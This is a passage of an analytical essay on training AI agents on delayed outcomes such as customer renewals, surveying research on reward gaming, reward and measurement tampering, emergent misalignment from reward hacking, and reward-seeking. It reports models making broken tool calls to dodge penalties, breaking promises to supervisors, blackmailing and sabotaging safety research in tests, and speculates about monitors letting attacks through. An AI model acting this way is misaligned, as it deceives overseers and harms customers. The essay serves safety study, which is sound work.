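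Flattery and false promises often have bad consequences later, so an obvious response is to measure the outcome later. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues support this approach: chatbots misled customers much less when the feedback came after the customer had learned about the purchase. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases clicks today but erodes trust in the recommender, and note that avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

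But they also find that a longer horizon can increase the incentive to influence people in two ways. First, it makes slow forms of influence possible, since training that counts only five steps can't reward a plan that takes ten. Second, it gives the agent more time to make up for any reward it loses by influencing someone. If changing someone lowers the reward by *C* once and raises it by *g* in every later period, the change becomes worthwhile after more than *C*/*g* of those periods.

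Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching. Suppose the system maximises the person's reactions at each moment, and the long-run average reward per step is higher after the switch than it could be without it, by more than some fixed amount. Then every optimal policy will cause the switch if the horizon is long enough.

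In the renewal example, suppose three things the agent could do had these effects on its average reward:

| What the agent does | Reward based on approval after one month | Reward based on renewal after twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Promises features that don't exist | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Builds reports that no other software can open | −0.02 | +0.12 |
| Repairs the data import | +0.03 | +0.10 |

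Waiting a year removes the reward for false promises, because customers discover that the features are missing and leave. It also turns the incompatible reports from a small loss into the most profitable action, ahead of repairing the import.

A longer horizon protects customers only if they recognise the harm before the company records the outcome and can still leave. Customers who depend on the reports recognise the harm but can't act on it. If the agent has changed what customers want, they may no longer see any harm. Customers who closed their accounts in the first month may not be in the data. A longer horizon also doesn't protect people who have no part in the decision to stay or leave, such as staff who suffer from a system that their manager likes.

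How long persuasion lasts affects which methods earn an agent reward when the outcome is distant. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If customers are similar, an agent rewarded on renewals would gain little from one persuasive conversation on the first day. It would gain more from persuading them repeatedly or just before they decide, or from making them dependent in ways that last without further persuasion.

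There is little direct evidence about training over such periods. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve.

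## Influencing the metric, the training record and the reward itself

The training algorithm receives a number that several programs have produced from an entry in the billing system, rather than the customer's decision itself. If the agent can influence those programs or the data they use, it can raise its reward without changing what the customer decides.

### From the renewal to the update

With observed reward, a renewal goes through six steps before it changes the agent:

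| Step | In the renewal example | How the agent could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The customer decides whether to renew | Mislead the customer |
| Measurement | The company checks for a payment on the renewal date | Switch on automatic renewal |
| Record | The billing system stores "renewed" or "not renewed" | Write a false renewal into the billing system |
| Filter | A program discards test accounts and incomplete logs | Leave the log incomplete when the customer seems likely to cancel |
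| Reward computation | A program matches the record to the rollout and gives 1 or 0 | Change the program |
| Update | The training algorithm adjusts the policy | Change the stored rollout or its reward before training uses them |

A measurement can be wrong even if every record is accurate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 customers would renew anyway. The agent switches on automatic renewal for everyone, which charges another 150 customers who had forgotten about the contract, and 100 of them get a refund the following month. If the company counts payments on the renewal date, it will find a renewal rate of 75%, although only 65% of customers stay.

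Filters are easy to overlook because they look like routine data cleaning. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 accounts are difficult to set up and only 20% of those customers renew, compared with 70% of the other 800. The overall renewal rate is 60%. If the agent leaves the log incomplete for every difficult account, the filter discards all 200, and the rate in the training data rises to 70% even though no more customers have renewed.

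A long delay also leaves more time for interference. A program that scores an answer to a maths question finishes within seconds, but the renewal record and the stored rollout have to stay intact for a year. The agent's work ends on the first afternoon, so it would have to set up any later change before then, for example by leaving a script that edits the billing record in month eleven. If it instead edited the record while working for a different customer, the extra reward would go to the earlier rollout, and training wouldn't directly reinforce the edit.

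When the reward is a prediction, the log, the filter and the reward program still affect it, but the billing system does not, at least until the company retrains the forecaster.

### Two problems in Cursor's live training

Cursor has found problems of this kind in a real product, its coding model Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' responses into rewards.

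Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

Training could have led Composer to break the calls without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues write that it did so deliberately. A discarded example causes no update, so training didn't reward broken calls directly. But every failure that stayed in the data made a genuine attempt at a hard task less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses became more likely, including broken calls. On easy tasks, successful attempts would have had the opposite effect.

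The other problem was that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which are often useful. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. Asking then scores higher on average than any edit with less than a 50% chance of success, whether or not the request was ambiguous. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward function to stop the decline.

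Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such behaviour a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, while real users trying to get something done are less forgiving. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and every attempted hack shows developers a flaw to fix.

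This argument is reasonable when feedback reaches the training data. But the filter discarded the examples in which users had a broken tool call to complain about, and Cursor discovered the excessive questions by monitoring the model's behaviour. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is in doubt.

The results suggest that live training can improve a model despite these problems. In A/B tests, users kept Composer's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour. A company that trains on renewals would receive the same bug reports a year late, and would receive none from customers who never notice a problem.

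### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways to get reward without doing the task. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, while in *reward tampering* it changes that process. For example, a coding model that split its code into artificially small functions to do well on a measure of complexity would be gaming the reward. If it edited the program that calculates the measure, it would be tampering. Reward gaming is broader than the gaming of forecasts described earlier, because it covers any flawed reward.

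The paper divides reward tampering into three types:

- *Reward function tampering* changes the rule that decides how much reward to give, for example by hacking the program that contains it.
- *Input tampering* gives that rule false information. The paper's example is an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera so that the task appears complete.
- *Feedback tampering* affects the information that trains the rule. An agent might prevent a user from giving feedback, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward.

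The paper illustrates the first two types with an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The agent should earn 1 point for each diamond in a goal area and lose 1 for each rock. But two squares each control one of these values, and the agent can switch a value between +1 and −1 by stepping on its square. An optimal agent sets both to +1 and then delivers rocks as well as diamonds. A proposed defence makes the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function.

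In another version, the reward function uses a view of only four squares near the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

The fake diamonds also make it harder for the agent to see where it is, because the agent and the reward function use the same view. The agent therefore has some reason to keep the view accurate. An agent that sets up accounts doesn't need the billing record to do its work, so it has no such reason to keep the record accurate.

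Whether something counts as tampering depends partly on what the designers intended. A robot changes its camera's view whenever it turns its head, but its designers expect that. The paper therefore defines input tampering as changing the relationship between the state of the task and the reward function's input beyond the intended range. Who or what makes the change also matters, since a user who rewrites the reward function may be correcting it.

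### Where each failure belongs

In the renewal example, the reward function for observed reward is the rule that gives 1 for a renewal and 0 otherwise, and its input is the billing record. For predicted reward, the reward function is the forecaster, its input is the log, and its feedback is the finished accounts used for retraining.

The table also shows which failures are performative, meaning that the forecast itself changes the outcome. An agent can talk a customer into renewing without a forecast, so doing that is not performative.

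| Failure | Type | Performative? |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours rollouts that the forecaster happens to overrate | Reward gaming | No, unless staff use the forecast |
| Reminders make the first day busy | Reward gaming | No, unless staff use the forecast |
| A false handover note misleads the forecaster | Disputed: input tampering or reward gaming | No, unless staff use the forecast |
| The agent keeps inflating signals after the forecaster has learned to expect it | Reward gaming | No, unless staff use the forecast |
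| The agent falsifies the results used to retrain the forecaster | Feedback tampering | No, unless staff use the forecast |
| Staff give extra help to customers with inflated forecasts | Reward gaming | Yes |
| The forecaster makes outcomes easier to predict | Reward gaming by the forecaster | Yes |
| The agent misleads customers or makes them dependent | Disputed: reward gaming or manipulation outside the scheme | No |
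| A chatbot flatters the people who rate it | Disputed: feedback tampering or reward gaming | No |
| Dissatisfied customers leave before the company counts renewals | Disputed: reward gaming or input tampering | No |
| Composer makes broken tool calls | Disputed: reward gaming or feedback tampering | No |
| Composer asks questions to avoid risky edits | Reward gaming | No |
| The agent writes a false renewal into the billing system | Input tampering | No |
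| The agent edits the reward program | Reward function tampering | No |

The false handover note is better described as input tampering. The company relies on the note to describe the set-up, and reporting an import that never happened breaks the connection between the two, just as the picture in front of the camera does. The case is still hard to classify because writing notes is part of the agent's job, the agent hasn't hacked anything, and a better forecaster might have checked the note against the account. Reminders are different because the log accurately records logins that took place, and the forecaster's mistake is to infer too much from them.

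This distinction isn't absolute. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also describes input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which a tampered input fools the reward function.

How to classify the flattering chatbot depends on how the developers use the ratings. If the ratings train a reward model, manipulating the raters is feedback tampering. If the rating itself is the outcome the developers reward, the rater is part of the agent's environment, as Kasirzadeh and Evans argued about users of recommender systems. The same reasoning applies to a customer who renews because of a lie. The record is accurate and the reward function is intact, so calling the lie "gaming" does little to explain what is wrong with it.

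Cursor's filter worked as written, so by the strict definition Composer was gaming the reward. But the broken calls also kept negative feedback out of training, as preventing a user from giving feedback would. In their survey, Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by classifying failures according to what the model exploits. They put exploits of logs and software interfaces in the same class as reward tampering and rewriting tests, because all affect the environment through which developers oversee the model.

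The distinction still matters in practice. Cursor could stop the broken calls by changing how it handled one kind of example. But if an agent can rewrite billing records, a better rule for converting them into reward won't help, because the records will still be false.

### When several measurements agree and are all wrong

Besides checking the billing record, the software company could count a renewal only if the customer had also logged in recently and answered a satisfaction survey. If each of these three checks wrongly passed 10% of failed accounts, independently of the others, only 1 failed account in 1,000 would pass all three. But an agent that can influence all three checks can make them all pass the same failed account.

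*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *measurement tampering* for cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements so that a result looks good when it isn't. This is mainly a form of input tampering. The paper introduces four text datasets for testing whether a classifier can recognise measurement tampering.

One dataset consists of short computer programs about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the vault, and three measurements then check the vault's greatest shine and hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports the right shine and description. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

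Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, all the measurements are good and the diamond is in the vault. Their training data include 20,000 programs in which tampering is possible. Of these, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake ones, so when all three measurements are good, the diamond is missing one time in five.

The classifier also gets 5,000 simpler programs in which the measurements are always right. It must use these to work out which of the harder cases are real, without being given the answers for the harder programs. If it were trained on the measurements, it might learn to predict only whether they will be good, and they are good for both real and fake positives. Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple baselines on most of their datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance.

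For the software company, the simpler cases could be accounts from before reinforcement learning, when the agent was still imitating the company's staff and they understood everything it did. But later accounts might look very different.

Another dataset is closer to a delayed outcome. It contains stories written by GPT-4 about an AI system that has to reach a profit target by a deadline. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In one story, the system plans to build a fake copy of the website, lead the auditor to it with a deceptive email and invent transaction records.

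Roger and colleagues built the tampering into these datasets, using hand-made program templates and instructions to GPT-4. The datasets can therefore test methods for detecting measurement tampering, but they aren't evidence that training leads an agent to tamper.

### Whether gaming leads to tampering

An agent may never try to forge a billing record during training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) points out that GRPO reinforces only behaviour the model already produces consistently. But if rewards for mild gaming made an agent more inclined to tamper, it might try to, and training could then reinforce tampering directly.

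Denison and colleagues reported this kind of generalisation in 2024. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, language models trained on easily discovered ways to exploit a reward went on to use more serious ones they hadn't been trained on, including reward tampering. Standard safety training didn't prevent this.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. After learning to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own training, their models also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. Eshuijs and colleagues note that the results of both experiments are hard to reproduce because the models are closed and the published details of the training are limited.

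Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*) repeated the second experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The models had to solve programming problems in environments with three known ways to cheat. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats.

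Two of the tests for wider misalignment gave the model a chance to protect or advance itself. In the "monitor" test, it learned that a system for detecting misaligned models was about to go into use, and it could try to stop this by blackmail. In the "colleague" test, it worked as a trading assistant whose role would grow if another human manager broke the rules, and it could invent a violation. The table gives results for some of the most misaligned models in the prompted version, and for every run that learned to cheat after training only on documents:

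| Model and source of information about cheats | Overall misalignment | Monitor test | Colleague test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
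| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The models learned to cheat much more consistently than they became misaligned in other ways. GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat in the prompted version but barely became more misaligned. In the version with documents, most of the increase for the Olmo models came from the colleague test. Even the 12.8% result is hard to interpret, because a similar model trained without an opportunity to cheat also became somewhat more misaligned.

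In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their average misalignment across a set of tests, including the monitor and colleague tests, had risen.

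Describing cheating in the prompt as acceptable for the task, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, prevented most of this rise. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to. This result suggests that the wider effects depend on how the model interprets cheating as well as on which actions training rewards. But Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the same technique in their models.

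Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model then spoke more favourably about cheating, but it became more misaligned when it learned to cheat than it did without the documents. Its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs with the documents, and between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs without them. Some of this difference was present before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model's results worse on the monitor test.

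These experiments provide only indirect evidence about the step from gaming to tampering. A program that exits before its tests run already interferes with the measurement, so the models were learning a form of input tampering from the start. The later tests measured other harmful behaviour, such as blackmail and false accusations. Denison and colleagues tested the step from gaming to tampering more directly, but with models that are now old.

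EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests whether learning some exploits makes a model more likely to use others. The group built a set of coding problems with 26 exploitable checking programs. Some exploits are as simple as adding a particular comment to the code. In a harder one, the submitted code interferes with the data used to calculate the correct answers, a form of input tampering. After training on some exploits, Qwen models used unfamiliar ones significantly more often, but only when told to cheat. GPT-OSS models did so even without that instruction. A company therefore couldn't assume that its own agent would behave like either group of models.

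## Whether training actually teaches agents to do this

A reward can favour manipulation without the agent learning to manipulate. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if, given enough capacity and training, the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Causal diagrams can show only whether an incentive can be present.

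If the software company retrains its forecaster every year, the agent could raise next year's rewards by making sure that customers who received reminders renew. The forecaster would then keep predicting renewals after busy first days. An algorithm that rewards each rollout only with the next day's forecast should keep the agent from learning to act on this incentive, but a change elsewhere in the training process can cause the agent to learn it after all.

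### Selecting among agents can reveal a hidden incentive

The experiments mentioned earlier, in which some agents gave up points to benefit the next day's agent, come from this paper. Krueger and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The 1 and 10 points given earlier simplify its payoffs. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round and one that always defects averages −0.5. Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm that counted only the current round almost always learned to defect, as intended.

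The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. The reward was unchanged, but agents in large populations now often learned to cooperate, especially when the replacements came at short intervals. If an interval covers several rounds, the outer loop can favour agents whose earlier cooperation has begun to raise their scores. Cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single round, apparently because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which raised its current score.

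The second explanation also fits the Q-learning agents, which had no outer loop. Ten out of 30 learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and fixed its starting state. Without this kind of setup, the agents always learned to defect, so the Q-learning result is weaker evidence than the one with selection.

In the same paper, Krueger and colleagues simulate a news recommender that learns to predict which article each user will click. Showing someone an article increases their interest in that kind of article and changes how likely they are to come back. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. With 20 recommenders and selection for accuracy every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users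 also changed faster. These extra changes appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. The researchers built such changes into the simulation, so the results show that selection can increase them but don't measure how large they are among real readers.

A company can create an outer loop without meaning to. Suppose it trains 20 versions of its agent on next-day forecasts and, a year later, keeps the versions whose customers renewed most. The training algorithm doesn't use renewals, but the company selects on them, so a version that happens to make customers dependent is more likely to be kept. This selection is crude because, if each version set up 1,000 accounts, chance alone would put the best of 20 about 3 percentage points above the average. It would easily pick out a version that raised renewals by 12 points through dependence, but would often miss one that raised them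 by 1 point.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment. If an agent gives something up to improve its environment, the next agent gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours that behaviour. In the small tests, context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level without selection, although with ten agents and the shortest interval, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce the drift. The researchers think it was unsuitable there because the copies diverged, so the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another.

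Sending each new customer to a different version would not help the software company, because the version that did the set-up would still get the credit for the renewal. Swapping versions could help if several served the same customer in turn and the company scored each one only on the month it served. A version that annoyed the customer in March to create dependence would then lose points in March, and later versions would gain any points that the dependence produced.

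### How much data each kind of manipulation needs

Even a revealed incentive has to stand out from chance before training can reinforce it reliably. A standard formula, which *Statistical primer* gives for comparing two averages, shows how many rollouts this takes:

*n* = 2σ² × (1.960 + 0.842)² / Δ².

Here *n* is the number of accounts for each of two options, σ is the standard deviation of the reward and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to 5% significance and 80% power, as before.

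If the reward is the observed outcome and 60% of accounts renew, σ² is 0.24, and detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9,400 accounts per option. If the reward is instead a forecast, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, σ² is 0.0025, and detecting the same gain in the forecast takes about 100 accounts per option.

| Gain in the average reward | Accounts per option, observed renewals | Accounts per option, forecasts |
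|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37,700 | 390 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 98 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 16 |

In every row, comparing options by forecast takes 1/96 as much data as comparing them by renewals, because 0.24 is 96 times 0.0025. A company that sets up 100 accounts a day could compare two options in two days using forecasts, but using renewals would take about six months of set-ups and then another year for the last results.

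A training algorithm adds up many small, noisy updates without testing them for significance, and some may point in the right direction long before the effect would be statistically significant. The calculation is therefore a guide to how quickly the useful part of those updates outgrows the noise. Multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't help, because it would also multiply the noise.

These numbers suggest that agents will usually learn to game a forecaster sooner than they learn to influence customers, if several assumptions hold. Gaming the forecaster must raise the forecast by about as much as influencing customers would raise renewals. The agent must try each option often enough, and the forecaster must stay the same while the agent learns. The noise must be independent from one account to the next. A persistent mistake by the forecaster doesn't count as noise here, because the agent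 learns to exploit it.

Forecasts also make genuine improvements to the set-up easier to learn, but may reflect them less clearly. In the earlier example, reminders raised the average forecast by 12 points, while a better configuration raised it by only 3.6. With the same noise, the agent would need about 11 times as many rollouts to learn the better configuration as to learn to send reminders, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

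A/B tests suggest that the real advantage of forecasts can be smaller than 96-fold. In *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, Jeunen (2024) combined short-term signals into metrics that could match the statistical power of a company's long-term metric with as little as 12% of the sample, an eightfold reduction. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a short-term metric is, the less it detects movements in the long-term one. The signals that teach an agent fastest may therefore be those least closely tied to the outcome.

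An agent can also learn slowly from a forecaster with little noise, if the forecaster gives nearly the same score to everything the agent does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for language models trained by policy gradient. If the scores of the model's likely answers have a variance *v*, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to *v*^(−1/3), so cutting *v* to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. A language model can therefore learn more slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly than from a much less accurate one that spreads its scores further apart. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy sometimes gave better results than the true reward for this reason. The agent would mainly learn from the renewal forecaster to do whatever changes the forecasts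 most, which could be the reminders.

The expected order has exceptions. An agent rewarded on observed outcomes could learn a tactic that raised renewals by 12 points after trying each option on about 260 accounts, though it would have to wait a year for the results. An agent might never learn to game a forecaster that logged into the account and checked the data import directly.

### Finding a behaviour without trying it

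Training reinforces only behaviour that the agent tries, so rare behaviour needs far more rollouts. Suppose the agent uses some trick in one of every 1,000 rollouts. Because there are plenty of ordinary rollouts to compare it with, the formula requires only half as many examples of the trick, about 49 with forecasts and 4,700 with observed renewals. But to produce those examples by chance, the agent would need about 49,000 rollouts with forecasts and 4.7 million with observed renewals.

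An agent that reasons about its reward could avoid this delay. If it learned that the forecaster counts logins, it might send reminders in half of its next rollouts, and about 200 rollouts would then be enough to detect a 2-point gain. The agent would have to understand what earns reward and act on that knowledge.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for the second part in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its *grader* rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model in training. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training.

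The researchers changed each model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. If the documents had covered only the grader's preference, the result would have been ambiguous, because the model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model may take such a statement as a test.

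The documents described what people and graders prefer but did not show AI models complying, so the model had no behaviour to copy. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did. This trend was clear on simple Python problems and mixed on some of the more realistic tasks. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

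Another test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could complete the task only by using it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

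In each case the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and a test about falsifying reports showed a similar change. But the late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty suppressed an existing habit, and the opposite belief had little effect on it. The code-style results are therefore better evidence that a model will adopt a behaviour because it believes doing so earns reward. The model already knew how to write both styles, though, and neither test required it to invent a new way to deceive its grader.

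The method seems to work reasonably well. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points in the cheating version and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, that these results match Redwood's own view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

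The researchers examined whether later versions of o3 had absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the trend. The results come from one family of models, without safety training and mostly on code, so they don't show how often a finished product that sets up accounts would behave this way. But they make it unsafe to assume that an agent will discover only what it comes across by chance. In the researchers' tests, versions of o3 also looked for the grader or read its code in up to a third of attempts, which is one way an agent could learn what a forecaster measures.

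### Agents that want to score well or to be selected

A model that follows its grader's preferences may have one of several goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines fitness-seekers as AI systems that aim to be selected, or aim at something that leads very directly to selection. In the renewal example, one such agent might aim for the highest reward over the whole rollout, while another might aim, at each step, only for the rewards that follow that step. If the only reward comes at the end of the rollout, the two would behave identically, so training could produce either.

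A third kind, which Redwood Research calls a *deployment influence-seeker*, wants to be the version the company deploys. It would give up reward if taking the reward might get it replaced. Suppose the company offered an agent a real chance to set its own reward to the maximum in a sealed test. An agent that wanted only reward should accept, and the company would discover the problem. An influence-seeker would decline, because it would expect the company to retire it if it accepted.

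If the company kept retiring the agents it caught, the remaining agents could be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. This is again selection by an outer loop, with the developers' inspections as the score. Redwood Research argues that fitness-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that works in every training task and requires no long-term plan. That is a reason to look for such agents, but Redwood is describing idealised types and expects real motives to be mixed. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't settle whether agents are fitness-seeking, because it doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another goal.

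How far ahead a reward-seeker looks depends partly on which actions share a reward. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one, and these can come from many separate transcripts. If the software company rewarded every set-up in a quarter based on that quarter's overall renewal rate, all those set-ups would form one episode. An agent working on one set-up would then have a reason to help the agents working on the others, including by covering up their mistakes.

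### Rewards that change long after the rollout

A company that uses the mixed design could keep revising the reward after it learns whether the customer renewed. For example, it might lower the reward in year three if the customer complains that the agent lied. This lets the company punish harm it discovers late, but it also extends the incentivised episode to the last revision, whose date might be unknown in advance.

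Suppose the company reviews 10% of old rollouts after three years, and something visible only then would change the reward by 0.5. This would change the agent's expected reward by 0.05, as much as a 5-point change in the renewal rate. Ordinary training would probably teach the agent little about the reviews, because few revisions would arrive and they would concern a much older policy. But a reward-seeking agent that knew about the reviews could take them into account from the start. It might behave more honestly or try to influence the reviewer.

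The most distant incentives would come from someone other than the company. Redwood Research describes an AI system that monitors another and considers letting an attack through because the attacker, once in control, could retroactively reward it. The reward would require few of the attacker's resources, so the monitor might expect it even without an explicit promise. An AI system that cares about rewards far in the future might even help later systems take over in the hope that they would reward it. Redwood Research calls this possibility speculative, and monitors may care too little about the future for it to matter.

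For monitors, it suggests that developers might delete the rollouts so that nobody could train on them later. A company that uses observed reward can't do this right away, because it has to keep every rollout until it knows the renewal outcome. It could delete each one after the final update, but then it couldn't punish a lie it discovers in year three.

### Carlsmith's two cases

Training on long-term results might also leave an agent with goals that extend beyond anything the training rewarded. Carlsmith considers two ways this could happen, which closely match observed and predicted reward.

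One way to train agents on long-term results is to use long episodes, such as a month or a year, and reward the model for what actually happens. This gives the model no direct reason to care about anything after the episode ends. Training penalises a model that gives up reward during a one-year episode for the sake of year five. Carlsmith still thinks long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about long-term consequences and becomes better at predicting them. He also has an intuition that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes, but he doesn't know how to justify it.

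The data calculation weakens the reassuring part of this argument. Suppose an agent cared about keeping customers dependent for five years, and pursuing that goal lowered first-year renewals by 2 percentage points. The company would need about 9,400 accounts per option to detect the loss, so training would push against the goal only slowly. If pursuing the goal didn't lower first-year renewals, training wouldn't push against it at all.

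The other way is to use short episodes and reward actions that look likely to produce good long-term results. The developer hopes that the model will learn to pursue those results. Carlsmith points out that it may learn to seek the evaluator's approval instead. But if the evaluator judges well and is hard to manipulate, the model may score best by working directly for the long-term result, without considering the evaluator. It would then have a goal that extends beyond its episode, and the episode's length would not limit how far.

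If the forecaster is easy to fool, the renewal agent will tend to game it and may lose interest in an account after day two. A better forecaster makes the agent more likely to want renewals, as the company hoped. But on day two, an agent that wants satisfied customers may look exactly like one that wants customers who can never leave. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a company's success three years from now. A reward based on what actually happened could reflect the harm done along the way, but an evaluator judging in advance may not foresee that harm, and so may not be able to tell which long-term goal it is teaching.

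Carlsmith concludes that both approaches make goals beyond the episode more likely. He expects developers to want such training anyway, because customers will pay for systems that pursue long-term aims. His argument is about what training might favour, and he offers no experiment comparing the two approaches.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a post written mainly by Anders, gives rough probabilities for whether agents that already seek reward care about it beyond the current episode. It gives 55% to agents that care only about reward in the current episode, 25% to agents that also want reward in later episodes and hide this so that training won't change them, and 20% to agents that also want later reward but don't hide it. These personal estimates depend partly on whether future training lets episodes affect one another. If it does, an agent that helped another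 rollout to its own detriment would lose reward. If the software company trained each set-up separately, that pressure would be missing, and an interest in later rewards could survive training even if the agent didn't hide it.

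## Keeping a forecaster accurate while an agent is trained on it

An agent will usually learn to game a forecaster sooner than it learns to influence customers, so a company that uses predicted reward has to protect the forecaster first. Retraining helps, but the results it needs take a year to arrive. In the meantime, the company can limit how far training moves the agent, lower the forecasts it trusts least, and correct the mistakes it knows about.

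### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from where it started. The agent then maximises

average forecast − β × KL divergence from the starting policy,

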